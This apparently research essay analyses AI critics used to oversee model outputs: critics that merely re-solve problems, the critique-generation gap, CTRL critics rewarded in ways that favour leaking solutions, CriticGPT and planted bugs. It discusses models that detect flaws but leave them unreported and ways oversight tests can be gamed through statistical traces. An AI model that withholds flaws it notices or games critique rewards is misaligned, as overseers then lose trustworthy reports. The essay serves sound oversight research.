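Kim and colleagues measured something very close to m. On HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even from different developers. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since two good models will agree on a right answer that the key marks wrong. Without correcting for this, a re-solver needs a solve rate above 38% on the HELM questions and above 30% on the HuggingFace questions for its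 verdicts to be useful.

These are averages, and the choice of models can make a big difference. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports results for four pairs of models on graduate-level science questions. Among cases where at least one model in a pair was wrong, the share in which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. The true m for each pair must be at least as high as its share, because the paper's denominator includes cases where only one model was wrong.

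Lu and colleagues found a related effect in critics that could check answers by any method. The more a critic's own solutions resembled the generator's, the more often it accepted wrong answers.

Re-solving a problem is a particularly weak way for a model to check its own answer. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models retry questions about medical images that they had answered incorrectly, without showing them their original answers. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer was compatible with the original error. A critic that checks an answer by comparing it with its own would have accepted the error in all of these cases.

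Polling more solvers doesn't necessarily help either. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the right answer, but a majority vote of the 15 was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

#### Reading the candidate first

The solve rate measures how often a critic solves the problem without seeing a candidate answer. Reading a correct solution might teach the critic how to solve the problem. Suppose it raises the critic's chance of reaching the right answer from 10% to 60%. If wrong solutions don't affect the critic, J rises from −0.08 to 0.42. But wrong solutions can be persuasive too. If reading them raises m from 0.2 to 0.6, J is only 0.06.

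This can go wrong, as in the problem about the primes, where GPT-4o's tidy solution apparently led the critic into a mistake it had avoided before. Hiding the solution from the critic would prevent this, but then the critic can only solve the problem again, and the medical-image result suggests that a second attempt often repeats the first error.

Still, this is a good objection. A critic that accepts a proof it could never have found, because it has checked that each step holds up, isn't re-solving the problem. The argument gives no reason to think that such a critic would fail on the problems it didn't solve.

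#### More computation

A critic can also raise its solve rate by thinking for longer. Pandit and colleagues didn't measure this directly, but found that longer reasoning improves checking. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.6 at its highest, on a 100-point scale that rewards both accepting correct steps and rejecting wrong ones. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgments from a smaller model, gpt-oss-20B, barely helped.

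In the simple model, raising s from 0.1 to 0.2 increases J from −0.08 to 0.04, which makes the verdicts slightly useful. But this only moves the boundary of the unsolved set. The generator can also think for longer, and people will then give it harder problems.

A better solver is not always a better critic, either. On one band of hard mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%. As critics, both had a balanced accuracy (the average of the acceptance and rejection rates) of roughly 0.7. For a pure re-solver, this average is (1 + J)/2. With m = 0.2, it would be 0.76 for the better solver and 0.64 for the other. So Qwen3-32B might well have judged more accurately by ignoring the working and just comparing answers.

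### Choosing a critic by its score

A diagnosing critic reads the working and looks for a flaw. If its J is 0.4 at every level of difficulty and m = 0.2, it does much worse than the re-solver on problems where s is 0.9, equally well where s is 0.5, and better on anything harder. At s = 0, its J is 0.4 and the re-solver's is −0.2.

A developer who tests both critics on easy problems will choose the re-solver, and may then use it where it does harm. Adding a few hard problems to the test may not change the choice. If 80% of the problems have s = 0.9 and 20% have s = 0.1, the re-solver's average J is 0.69, still far above the other critic's 0.4. This is a further problem with grading critics only on their verdicts, a practice that Tang and colleagues criticise.

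The constant 0.4 is generous to the diagnosing critic, because a critic is unlikely to read research mathematics as well as it reads school arithmetic. But the ranking will still reverse at some point if the diagnosing critic's J stays above zero on problems that the re-solver never solves.

Real critics' scores can fail to transfer to a harder benchmark. Pandit and colleagues tested critics on finding the first error in a solution and compared the results with scores on ProcessBench, an older and easier benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score each step of a solution, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on their test. Llama-3.3-70B dropped from 58.0 to 2.5.

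Re-solving doesn't explain these drops, however. The weaker critics in *Hard2Verify* failed because they marked nearly every step as correct, whereas a re-solver that can't solve the problem rejects nearly every step. Most of the questions were also open-ended, so a critic had no short final answer to match. So even when a critic doesn't re-solve, its score on easy problems can be a poor guide to its performance on hard ones.

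### What remains to be measured

The argument does establish that a critic whose verdicts depend only on a match cannot have a positive J on problems it never solves, however well it does on others. This follows from arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on the model or how it was trained.

Whether a particular critic works this way is an empirical question. The examples from Zhou and colleagues suggest that real critics mix methods, and that a single critic may compare answers in one case and follow the generator's working in the next. Experiments would also be needed to measure m and to test whether reading a correct solution helps a critic more than reading a wrong one misleads it.

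The biggest open question is how quickly diagnosing critics get worse as problems get harder. Some signs are discouraging. Pandit and colleagues note that their ranking of critics roughly follows the models' ability to solve hard problems, and they suggest that checking may require some solving ability. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that models judged less accurately on requests where they had failed to improve a flawed response themselves. If critics that read the working fail on much the same problems as critics that re-solve them, an overseer gains little by preferring one kind to the other, and the worry about the unsolved set applies to both.

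## How the gap between critique and generation is measured

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly and points out the flaw in 60% of its wrong answers. The two percentages count different things, so subtracting them doesn't show whether the model is better at criticism than at answering. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues devised a common scale by measuring how much a model's answers improve when its own judgments or critiques decide which answer to keep. Their models are long out of date, but most later discussion of a "gap" goes back to this idea, and one of their results seems to directly support the case against critics that re-solve the problem.

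### Choosing the better of two answers

The generator answers the same question twice, and Saunders and colleagues compare three numbers:

- G is the average quality of a single answer.
- D is the average quality of the answer that a discriminator picks from the two. The discriminator is the same model, asked whether an answer contains flaws, and it picks the answer for which "yes" is less probable.
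- C is the average quality of the answer that survives criticism better. The model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the answer with the less severe flaw wins.

For artificial tasks such as addition, an oracle (a program with access to the correct answers) replaced the person and checked only whether each critique was valid.

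The gaps are the differences between these numbers. The GD gap, D − G, is positive if the model can tell which of its answers is worse. The GC gap, or critique-generation gap, is C − G, and it is positive if the model's critiques can show which answer is worse. The CD gap, D − C, is positive if the model recognises bad answers that its critiques fail to expose. Saunders and colleagues found the CD gap especially interesting, because a model that notices a flaw and doesn't mention it is a poor assistant to an overseer.

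A discriminator's accuracy can overstate how well it judges answers, because it can score well by recognising hard questions, where most answers are wrong. Having it compare two answers to the same question removes this advantage.

### What the 2022 experiments found

Saunders and colleagues tested models of several sizes on summarising what a passage says about a topic, and on four artificial tasks. The GD and GC gaps were consistently positive, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. The CD gap depended on the task:

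| Task | What a critique must contain | Which did better |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | A flaw, described in words | Discrimination |
| 3-SAT | A clause that the assignment doesn't satisfy | Discrimination |
| Adding six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Critique |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | A wrongly answered question and the correct option | Critique |
| Alphabetising a list | A missing or extra word, or two neighbouring words in the wrong order | Critique |

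On summaries, the CD gap stayed about the same as models got larger. It may have shrunk with size on most of the artificial tasks, but not on RACE. So there was no sign that making a model larger would be enough to get it to report every flaw it could detect in a summary.

Unreported flaws may explain only part of the gap on summaries. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a discriminator might rate an answer by which of their hired writers it sounds like, since some writers may make more mistakes than others. That would help it choose between answers without giving it anything to put in a critique. The people who rated the summaries also overlooked flaws, so the measure of quality was unreliable.

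### What the critic has to know

In one of the 3-SAT examples, the assignment makes a and f false and g true, and the critique quotes the clause "not-g or f or a". A reader can check that the clause fails by looking up the three values, without needing a solution. The critique doesn't show how to repair the assignment, because changing any of the three variables might break another clause.

In the addition example, by contrast, the critique gives away the whole solution. The question is 505,579 + 900,050, the generator's answer is 1,505,629, and the critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. Changing that digit gives the correct answer, 1,405,629. In the RACE example, the generator has answered two multiple-choice questions about a passage, and the critique is that the answer to question 2 should be A. To write this, the critic has to answer question 2 itself. A critic that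 scores well on addition or RACE has therefore done a good deal of solving, and may have done nothing else.

Saunders and colleagues point out that the size of the gap may depend on the task. Computing a hash, a short scrambled code derived from a piece of data, might show no gap, presumably because the obvious way to check the code is to compute it again, while finding data that produces a given hash might show a large one. They also list "Evaluation is not always easier than generation" among the limitations of their work, with the example of a plan for solving climate change. Judging the plan may raise complex economic questions, and judging the answers to those may require predictions about the effects of climate change. In such a case, the help an overseer gets may be no easier to evaluate than the original plan.

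### The search effect

Alphabetising doesn't fit the pattern. A critique can point out that "evolve" shouldn't come before "estimate" without giving the full sorted list, yet critique still did better than discrimination. So what a critique has to contain doesn't determine the sign of the CD gap.

Saunders and colleagues suspect that a "search effect" is responsible. The critic can raise objections it has little confidence in because the oracle discards the wrong ones, but no oracle filters the discriminator's judgments.

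A little algebra, which is not in their paper, shows how much this can matter. Suppose each answer to a problem is right with probability p, and the critic writes a valid critique of a wrong answer with probability v. No critique of a right answer is valid, and a coin toss settles ties. The critic can only make a difference when one answer is right and the other wrong, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). It then exposes the wrong answer with probability v, which raises the chance of keeping the right one from 1/2 to (1 + v)/2. The GC gap is therefore

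C − G = v · p(1 − p).

If the discriminator picks the right answer from such a pair with probability a, the GD gap is

D − G = (2a − 1) · p(1 − p).

A RACE critic that guesses blindly has six possible critiques to choose from, because there are two questions with three other options each. If one of the generator's answers is wrong, a blind guess is valid one time in six, which is as good as a discriminator that picks correctly 58% of the time. On addition, a blind guess would be valid only about one time in 63 (seven digits with nine other values each), so guessing helps much less unless the critic can narrow down where the error is.

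Suppose an addition critic simply does the sum again and is exactly as good at sums as the generator. Then v is at least p, because a correct total always yields a valid critique. By the same formula, the GC gap at p = 0.5 is at least 12.5 points, even though the critic hasn't evaluated anything. Its mistakes don't count against it because the oracle discards them. A positive GC gap on addition is therefore what re-solving alone would produce.

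Saunders and colleagues considered replacing the oracle with the model's own opinion of whether its critique was helpful. They suspected that critique would then fall behind discrimination on addition, alphabetising and RACE, but they didn't test this. They also argued that the search effect is a real advantage of involving a person, which seems right whenever the person can check the objection.

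### Whether the gap vanishes on unsolved problems

The gaps were positive except where models were completely unable to do the task. This exception is not necessarily proof that a critic is no use on problems it can't solve.

But a perfect critic would have produced the same result. Someone who always chooses correctly between two answers ends up with a right one unless both are wrong. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)², so the gain over a single answer is

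1 − (1 − p)² − p = p(1 − p).

| Chance that one answer is right | After a perfect choice between two | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 10% | 19% | 9 points |
| 1% | 1.99% | 0.99 points |
| 0% | 0% | 0 points |

When p is zero, both answers are wrong, so neither is a better choice. A 3-SAT critic could name a violated clause in every wrong assignment, including those for formulas the model never solves. An overseer would find this critic very useful, because she could reject each wrong assignment by checking the three literals in the named clause. Yet its GC gap on those formulas would be zero, the same as that of a critic that writes nonsense.

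Sampling more answers helps only on problems that the model sometimes solves. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a perfect choice among 100 answers succeeds 63% of the time, but no choice can succeed on a problem it never solves.

Average accuracy also doesn't determine the largest possible gain. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem in a test, the largest possible gain is 25 points. If it always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, its average accuracy is still 50%, but no gain is possible. The gap depends on how much the model's answers to the same problem vary in quality, as well as on how well it can judge them.

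Saunders and colleagues plotted a perfect discriminator's score alongside their results for the artificial tasks, and chose tasks that were "difficult but possible for most models". Their method therefore works where they mainly used it, but it can't show what critics do on the unsolved problems.

Two of their other measurements don't have this limit. One is the share of flawed answers for which the model writes a helpful critique, which is meaningful even if every answer is flawed. Larger models wrote helpful critiques for a larger share of their flawed summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. But this doesn't measure false objections to good answers. The other measurement used pairs of summaries that people had written, one honest and one deliberately misleading. The largest model tried to pick the honest one, either by judging the summaries directly or by writing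 critiques and rating how helpful they were. Its critique-based picks became more accurate when it chose the best critique from a larger set, but they were never as accurate as its direct judgments.

### What later studies measure

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, also selected among a model's own answers, but sampled 128 per question. They define the gap as the accuracy of the answers the model's own verification favours minus the accuracy of all the answers. They state that there can be no improvement unless the answers vary in quality.

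They also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. This is fairer to a model that is already 99% accurate, but it doesn't help when accuracy is low. If each answer is correct with probability p, a perfect choice between two answers has a relative gap of p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p, so a flawless verifier would appear to get worse as the problems got harder.

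Their Sudoku results do show failures of checking. The puzzles were 4×4, and a filled grid is easy to check. Qwen2-72B got 8.8% of its attempts right, and filtering raised its accuracy by 17.0 points. For the three smaller Qwen2 models, filtering changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The 7B model got 2.1% of its attempts right. If all the puzzles had been equally hard for it, about 93% of them would have had at least one correct grid among the 128 attempts, so a good checker would have had correct grids to select. Song and colleagues suggest that small models lack the reasoning to carry out even this easy check.

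*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained some models only to answer questions and others only to judge their own solutions. The models trained to answer got better at answering without a matching improvement in judging. But the models trained to judge answered about as well as the others, and sometimes better. They may have learned to judge partly by re-solving the problems, but if judging were only re-solving, training on answers would probably have improved it more.

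Other researchers supply the answers to be judged, which removes the p(1 − p) limit. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained models on invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. They then asked the models to produce each fact, to accept the correct version and to reject a corrupted one. They scored the models' judgments by balanced accuracy, so guessing scores 50%. At some points in training, models scored well above 50% while their own answers were almost never right. A test that asked them to choose between two of their own answers would have missed this skill.

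By contrast, Song and colleagues found gaps of less than one point on trivia questions. The source of the wrong answers may explain some of the difference. A model presumably finds its own wrong answers plausible, while a wrong answer from someone else may be easy to reject. Davidson and colleagues note that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". Recognising a fact from training is also very different from finding a flaw in an argument.

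Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, proposed a test that comes closer to criticism. An evaluator sees either a real answer or a copy with a subtle flaw planted in it. The original doesn't have to be correct, only better than the flawed copy, so the test can use problems that no model has solved. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), he explained how to measure a discriminator-critique gap this way, by comparing a model's accuracy at telling the two versions apart to how often its critique mentions the planted flaw.

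A discriminator's accuracy and a critic's rate of naming flaws need to be put on the same scale before anyone compares them, because a discriminator that guesses is right half the time, while a critic that guesses will almost never name the flaw. Suppose a discriminator notices 40% of planted flaws, raises no false alarms, and guesses the rest of the time. It will be right on 70% of side-by-side pairs. A critic that names 40% of the flaws has then reported everything the discriminator noticed.

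An audience member at Leike's talk raised the harder problem that planting a flaw might leave statistical traces in the text, which a model could use to pick out the damaged version without understanding what is wrong with it. Leike agreed that these traces could be difficult to remove. The traces would inflate the discriminator's score much more than the critic's, because the critic has to name the flaw.

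## Code critics trained on whether the revised program passes

Saunders and colleagues needed people, or an oracle that knew the answers, to score critiques. With code, a developer can instead pass the critique to the generator, let it revise its program, and run the revision on unit tests, which check that particular inputs produce the right outputs. The critique gets credit if the revision passes. The developer can then train a critic on thousands of problems without paying anyone to read its critiques, but nobody checks what the critiques say.

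### How CTRL works

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic this way, using a method called CTRL. The critic and the generator both start as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for writing code, and training changes only the critic. The critic reads a problem and a program but sees no test results. It writes an analysis, suggestions for improvement, and a verdict of correct or incorrect. Its prompt tells it not to provide direct solutions.

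Training starts with supervised learning. The untrained model writes critiques using a hint drawn from the test results. If the program passes some of the tests, the hint gives an input on which it fails and the expected and actual outputs. If it fails every test, the hint is a suggestion to ask for a fresh start. Xie and colleagues then train the critic to produce the same critiques without the hints.

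The critic is then trained by reinforcement learning, using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It writes eight critiques of a program, and the generator writes one revision for each. A critique gets a reward of 1 if its revision passes every test and 0 otherwise. GRPO makes critiques more likely if their reward is above the average for the eight.

### What the reward leaves out

Let x be the problem, y′ the first program, c the critique and y the revision. R(y) is 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 otherwise. The critic, whose parameters are θ, writes c with probability Q_θ(c | x, y′), and the generator then writes y with probability π(y | x, y′, c). With the terms regrouped, CTRL maximises the average, over problems and first programs, of

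Σ_c Q_θ(c | x, y′) · V(c), where V(c) = Σ_y π(y | x, y′, c) · R(y).

V(c) is the chance that the revision passes once the generator has read critique c. Nothing else about the critique affects the objective, so a diagnosis and a finished program with the same V(c) are worth the same. A critique that contains a correct program should have a V(c) close to 1, because the generator only has to copy the program. An accurate diagnosis may have a much lower V(c), because the generator still has to find the repair.

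Suppose, with invented numbers, that a critic can write a correct program 30% of the time and correctly diagnose the fault 60% of the time, and that the generator repairs a third of correctly diagnosed faults. The average reward is then 0.3 for leaking a solution and 0.2 for diagnosing the fault. Training will favour leaking, even though this critic diagnoses correctly twice as often as it solves the problem.

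When the critic can't solve a problem, leaking a solution earns no reward and diagnosing is the better strategy. But the critic may learn little from such problems. If all eight critiques in a group fail, their rewards are equal and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. When 30% of critiques lead to a passing revision, a group of eight contains at least one success 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸). When only 1% do, this falls to 8%. Xie and colleagues consider it an advantage that training concentrates on problems that are neither too easy nor too hard.

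Some features of CTRL discourage leaks. The prompt forbids direct solutions, and a small penalty in the full training objective keeps the critic close to its supervised version. Each critique is also limited to 768 tokens (words or pieces of words) during reinforcement learning, but a program of forty short lines would easily fit. Other training methods change the reward to counter leaks.

### CTRL's results

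Xie and colleagues tested the critic on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. The pass rate is the share of programs that pass every test, and the other columns show the share of all programs that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong:

| Critic | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.88% |
| Untrained | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
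| After supervised training | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% |
| After reinforcement learning | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |
| The same, five rounds | 9.21% | 0.85% | 16.24% |

These percentages fit a total of 825 programs, or five runs on 165 problems. If so, the generator first wrote 65 correct programs. The supervised critic led to 29 repairs but broke 25 correct programs, while the critic trained by reinforcement learning led to 39 repairs and broke seven. Reinforcement learning therefore gained 28 correct programs over supervised training, and a full account of CTRL has to explain both the 10 that came from extra repairs and the 18 that came from breaking fewer programs.

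The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger generator than the one it had trained with. GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 20.61% to 23.03% after one round and 25.45% after five.

Even so, one round repaired only about 5% of the wrong programs (4.73 out of 92.12). In a simulation that Xie and colleagues used to motivate their work, even the "weak" critic repaired 15%.

#### Telling right from wrong

Xie and colleagues also measured how well the critic's verdicts matched the test results. They used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for passing and failing programs. Each F1 score combines the share of the critic's calls for that group that are correct with the share of programs in the group that it finds. The critic's macro F1 was 61.19 before training, 68.55 after supervised training and 69.10 after reinforcement learning.

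Supervised training thus improved the verdicts but left the pass rate the same as with the untrained critic. Reinforcement learning raised the pass rate by 3.4 points but barely changed macro F1. At face value, the critic learned to write more useful feedback without getting better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, as one would expect if it had learned to put more of the solution into its feedback.

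Macro F1 may hide a real change, though. The paper gives a much higher F1 for passing programs (93.19 after reinforcement learning) than for failing ones (45.02). This is arithmetically impossible if the test used the generator's own first programs, because 92% of them fail. The two labels may have been swapped. On that assumption, it is possible to work out approximate acceptance and rejection rates, and J, the rate of accepting correct programs minus the rate of accepting wrong ones:

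| Critic | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 66% | 81% | 0.47 |
| After supervised training | 37% | 96% | 0.33 |
| After reinforcement learning | 63% | 90% | 0.53 |

On this reconstruction, the supervised critic got its good macro F1 by rejecting nearly every program, and its verdicts were the worst of the three. This would fit the 25 correct programs it broke. Reinforcement learning then repaired the verdicts too, so better judgment could explain part of the gain in the pass rate. The reconstruction rests on guesses about the labels and the test set, but it gives good reason not to treat the flat macro F1 as proof of leaking.

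### Leaked programs or better advice

The trained critic made the generator rewrite much more of its code than the untrained model did. Xie and colleagues scored the similarity between each revision and the program it replaced from 0 to 1, ignoring variable names. The average was 0.482 with the untrained model's critiques and 0.313 with the trained critic's.

Leaking would explain this, since a generator that copies a new program throws away the old one. It would also explain why an untrained critic that received the test results led to 32 repairs, seven fewer than the trained critic, which saw no test results. The trained critic may have been supplying more than the location of the fault.

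A very different revision could still be the result of good advice, because a critic should tell the generator to replace an algorithm that is wrong for the problem. But the supervised stage also taught the critic to recommend starting over when a program failed every test. The generator would then write a new program even if the critique contained nothing else of value.

#### What the sample critiques contain

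The appendix prints three of the trained critic's critiques, and none of them contains code. One concerns numbers arranged in a circle. The input marks each neighbouring pair as equal (E) or unequal (N), and the program must decide whether any numbers fit these marks. The critique outlines a complete and correct algorithm, which groups the positions joined by E and then checks that no N joins two positions in the same group. The generator only has to turn this into code. On Kadir's five-level scale of disclosure, the critique would probably be at the fourth level, a named procedure. It gives no input on which the original program fails.

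Another critique concerns a program meant to count the substrings of a binary string that have at most k zeros or at most k ones. The generator's program counts the substrings that meet each condition and adds the two totals, so it counts some of them twice, as in the problem about multiples of 3 and 5. For the string "10" and k = 1, it returns 6 instead of 3. The critique mentions the overlap but also wrongly claims that the program doesn't consider every substring. It then recommends going through all the substrings with nested loops, which would give the right total even if the whole diagnosis were wrong.

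It is also slow, and such advice may make programs more likely to run out of time. On LiveCodeBench, the collection of recent contest problems that this example comes from, 10.54% of programs ran out of time without a critic, compared with 16.61% with the trained one.

Three examples can't show how common leaks are, and Xie and colleagues do not report how often the critiques contain code. They also do not report the trained critic's own solve rate. This omission matters more, because reinforcement learning on 18,820 programming problems could have made the critic a better programmer. The 7.88% solve rate is only for the model before that training.

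#### A critic weaker than its generator

The result with GPT-4o is the best evidence against leaking. By the same count as before, GPT-4o succeeded on 170 of the 825 attempts and the critic's base model on only 65. With the trained critic's feedback, GPT-4o repaired 41 programs. If all 41 repairs were copied from solutions in the feedback, the critic would have to solve many problems that GPT-4o had just failed, even though its base model solved few problems overall.

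But GPT-4o repaired 29 programs even with the untrained critic's feedback. Some of those repairs probably came just from having another try, so leaking would only need to explain the 12 extra repairs with the trained critic, and it quite possibly does. The trained critic also led GPT-4o to break fewer correct programs, 21 compared with 32 for the untrained critic.

Xie and colleagues don't report a condition in which the generator revises without feedback, which is the control Saunders and colleagues used. In the closest condition, the original generator revised from the raw test results without a critique and reached 8.97%. The revisions also used a different sampling setting from the first programs. Both problems make it harder to say how much a critic improves on no critic, though they don't affect comparisons between critics.

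#### Other benchmarks

The gains were much smaller on easier problems. On LiveCodeBench, one round with the trained critic raised the original generator's pass rate from 30.54% to 33.21%, compared with 32.14% for the untrained critic. GPT-4o went from 32.32% to 33.39% with the trained critic and to 35.36% with the untrained one, so training made the critic less helpful to GPT-4o on this benchmark. On MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks, the original generator gained one point and GPT-4o gained 0.16.

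If the critic helped mostly by leaking solutions, it should have helped GPT-4o more on LiveCodeBench, where the critic's base model solved almost as many problems as GPT-4o did. But the two models may have solved largely the same problems, in which case the critic would have had few solutions that GPT-4o lacked.

Before training CTRL, Xie and colleagues paired untrained critics and generators of three sizes and gave the critics the test results. They conclude that critics weaker than their generators usually make the results worse. Their figures for CodeContests don't support this. A critic with 7 billion parameters lowered the pass rate of a 14-billion-parameter generator by 9% in relative terms and made no difference to a 32-billion-parameter one, while a 14-billion-parameter critic raised the largest generator's pass rate by 30%. So few programs passed that none of these changes means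 much.

### CriticGPT and planted bugs

CriticGPT's 2024 models are long out of date, but its training signal is a useful contrast because it came from human ratings of critiques. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to edit subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in code review, and were asked to check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered program, noting whether each one caught the planted bug and whether it reported bugs that didn't exist. A reward model learned to predict the contractors' overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

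No generator revises anything in this process, so a critique is not rewarded for being easy to copy from. The contractors could also see a description of the bug, so they would presumably give a poor rating to a critique that offered a correct program without mentioning the bug.

Finding a planted bug need not require writing the program either. Most of the code is as the generator left it, and the critic may only have to notice one line that doesn't fit. This can also be true of bugs that nobody planted. Asked for a function that opens only files inside the directory /safedir, ChatGPT wrote a program that checks whether the path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that a directory with a similar name would pass the check. The path "/safedir2/passwords" would be a witness, and the overseer could check it without knowing how to write a safe version. CriticGPT also recommended a better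 function for the check, but its objection doesn't depend on that repair.

CriticGPT could still have found some bugs by writing its own version of the program and comparing the two. McAleese and colleagues do not report whether it could have solved the tasks, so their results don't show how well it critiques code for tasks it can't solve. Planted bugs may also be unusually easy to diagnose, because a contractor who changes one line creates a local fault, while a model writing the program may choose an entirely wrong method. McAleese and colleagues warn that the planted bugs differ from natural errors and that real bugs can be spread over many lines, a case they did not investigate.

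Models were trained to recognise which programs a contractor had altered, to test the worry that edits leave statistical traces. Small models struggled, but accuracy improved steadily with size, so a large critic might get some help from such traces.

#### Comparison with human reviewers

The human reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience, took a median of about 50 minutes per review, and could run the code. CriticGPT and ChatGPT with a suitable prompt both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

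McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that people made fewer comments. A critic that makes more claims is more likely to hit the planted bug with one of them, which is the search effect again. The models also invented many more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did, although CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. When people edited CriticGPT's critiques, they caught about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false claims.

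In a separate test, CriticGPT reviewed training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When it reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique lowered the answer's rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers it had already flagged.

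### Rewarding only the verdict

A developer can remove the incentive to leak by leaving the feedback out of the reward. In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a model a problem and a program and rewarded it only if its final verdict, true or false, agreed with the tests. They used this task for 20% of the training data and ordinary programming problems for the rest. They wanted to train a better programmer rather than a critic for an overseer.

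Without a reviser, the critic has no one to leak a solution to, but the verdict reward still permits re-solving, just as the refinement reward permits leaking. The model can write its own program in its reasoning, compare the two, and earn the reward whether or not it can explain the fault. Qwen3-4B, the smaller of the two models that Ruan and colleagues trained, was in a good position to do this because it solved 43.72% of the training problems before training, while the model that wrote the programs to be judged solved 32.20%.

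The labels also discouraged careful reading. To avoid penalising correct programs that ran out of time, Ruan and colleagues labelled a program correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests. A critic that correctly identified a bug in a rare case could therefore lose its reward.

Training on the mixture did improve programming. The smaller model averaged 47.2 across several coding benchmarks, compared with 45.7 after training on programming alone, 44.5 after training on verdicts alone, and 44.8 before training. On LiveCodeBench, however, training on verdicts alone raised the score from 54.2 to 56.6, the same gain as training on programming. Learning to judge programs seems to have partly trained the model to solve programming problems, though Ruan and colleagues chose their checkpoints using this benchmark, so the scores on it may be a little high.

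Ruan and colleagues had the trained model write ten programs for each LiveCodeBench problem and 64 critiques of each program, then kept the program with the most favourable verdicts. This selection brought no improvement. A critic that re-solves the problem would be expected to fail in this way, since it would tend to repeat the mistake it was supposed to catch, but a critic that is bad at reading code would fail too.

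### Code critics in 2026

Newer training methods often combine the refinement reward with something else. *SCOPE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a critic both for the quality of its critique and for whether the revised program passes. The critic has 7 billion parameters and the generator 30 billion, and the critic began as a model for writing formal proofs. On a newer version of LiveCodeBench, the pass rate was 20.6% for the generator alone, 36.6% with an established feedback method called Reflexion, and 39.4% with the critic. *SCOPE*'s revisions also changed fewer lines than Reflexion's, with a median of 28 compared with 35. A proof model might well be poor at writing Python, which would make leaks less likely, but these comparisons don't include the critic working alone.

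*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) rewards a critic of web pages for judging requirements correctly before it adds any reward for helping the revision. In *ExecuCritic*, Cao and He (2026) drop the revision reward and train their critic to predict whether a program passes, to rank passing programs above failing ones, and to name the type of failure, such as a timeout.

*Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on leaks. Its generators are coding agents, which work on a repository step by step, running commands and editing files. A critic comments every five or ten steps. The paper tests this setup on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Claude Opus 4.6 acted as critic under two prompts, a detailed one that allowed specific instructions and a high-level one that ruled out code, commands and technical suggestions.

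Gandhi and colleagues took a sample of 50 issues and counted how many lines of each final patch the agent had copied from the critic. With the detailed prompt, 23 of the 50 patches had more than 30% of their lines copied, compared with one under the high-level prompt. The agents resolved 32 issues with detailed critiques and 22 with high-level ones, a difference Gandhi and colleagues attribute to copying. In one case, the critic wrote out the corrected function and the agent reproduced it exactly. In another, the critic suggested two designs and the agent built its patch around the wrong one.

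The results on all 500 issues show how much help remains without the code:

| Agent | No critic | High-level critiques | Detailed critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 26.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 38.2% | 48.0% |

For both agents, the high-level critiques produced well over half as much gain as the detailed ones. Leaks mattered a great deal, but most of the improvement didn't need them. That improvement may still have required a critic that could solve the issue, because a model that has privately found the fix can give good directions without writing any code. Gandhi and colleagues don't report Opus's own resolve rate in this set-up.

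They also trained much smaller critics, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to imitate Opus's high-level critiques. The best of these raised the resolve rates of six larger agents by between 5.6 and 16.0 points. This seems to be good evidence that a critic can help with problems it can't solve, though the kind of help varied. GLM-4.7-Flash gained the most, rising from 21.6% to 37.6%. It submitted a patch in only 36.0% of runs on its own and in 83.4% with the critic, but the share of submissions that were correct fell from 60% to 45%. So this gain came from getting the agent to submit more often, which takes no insight into the bug.

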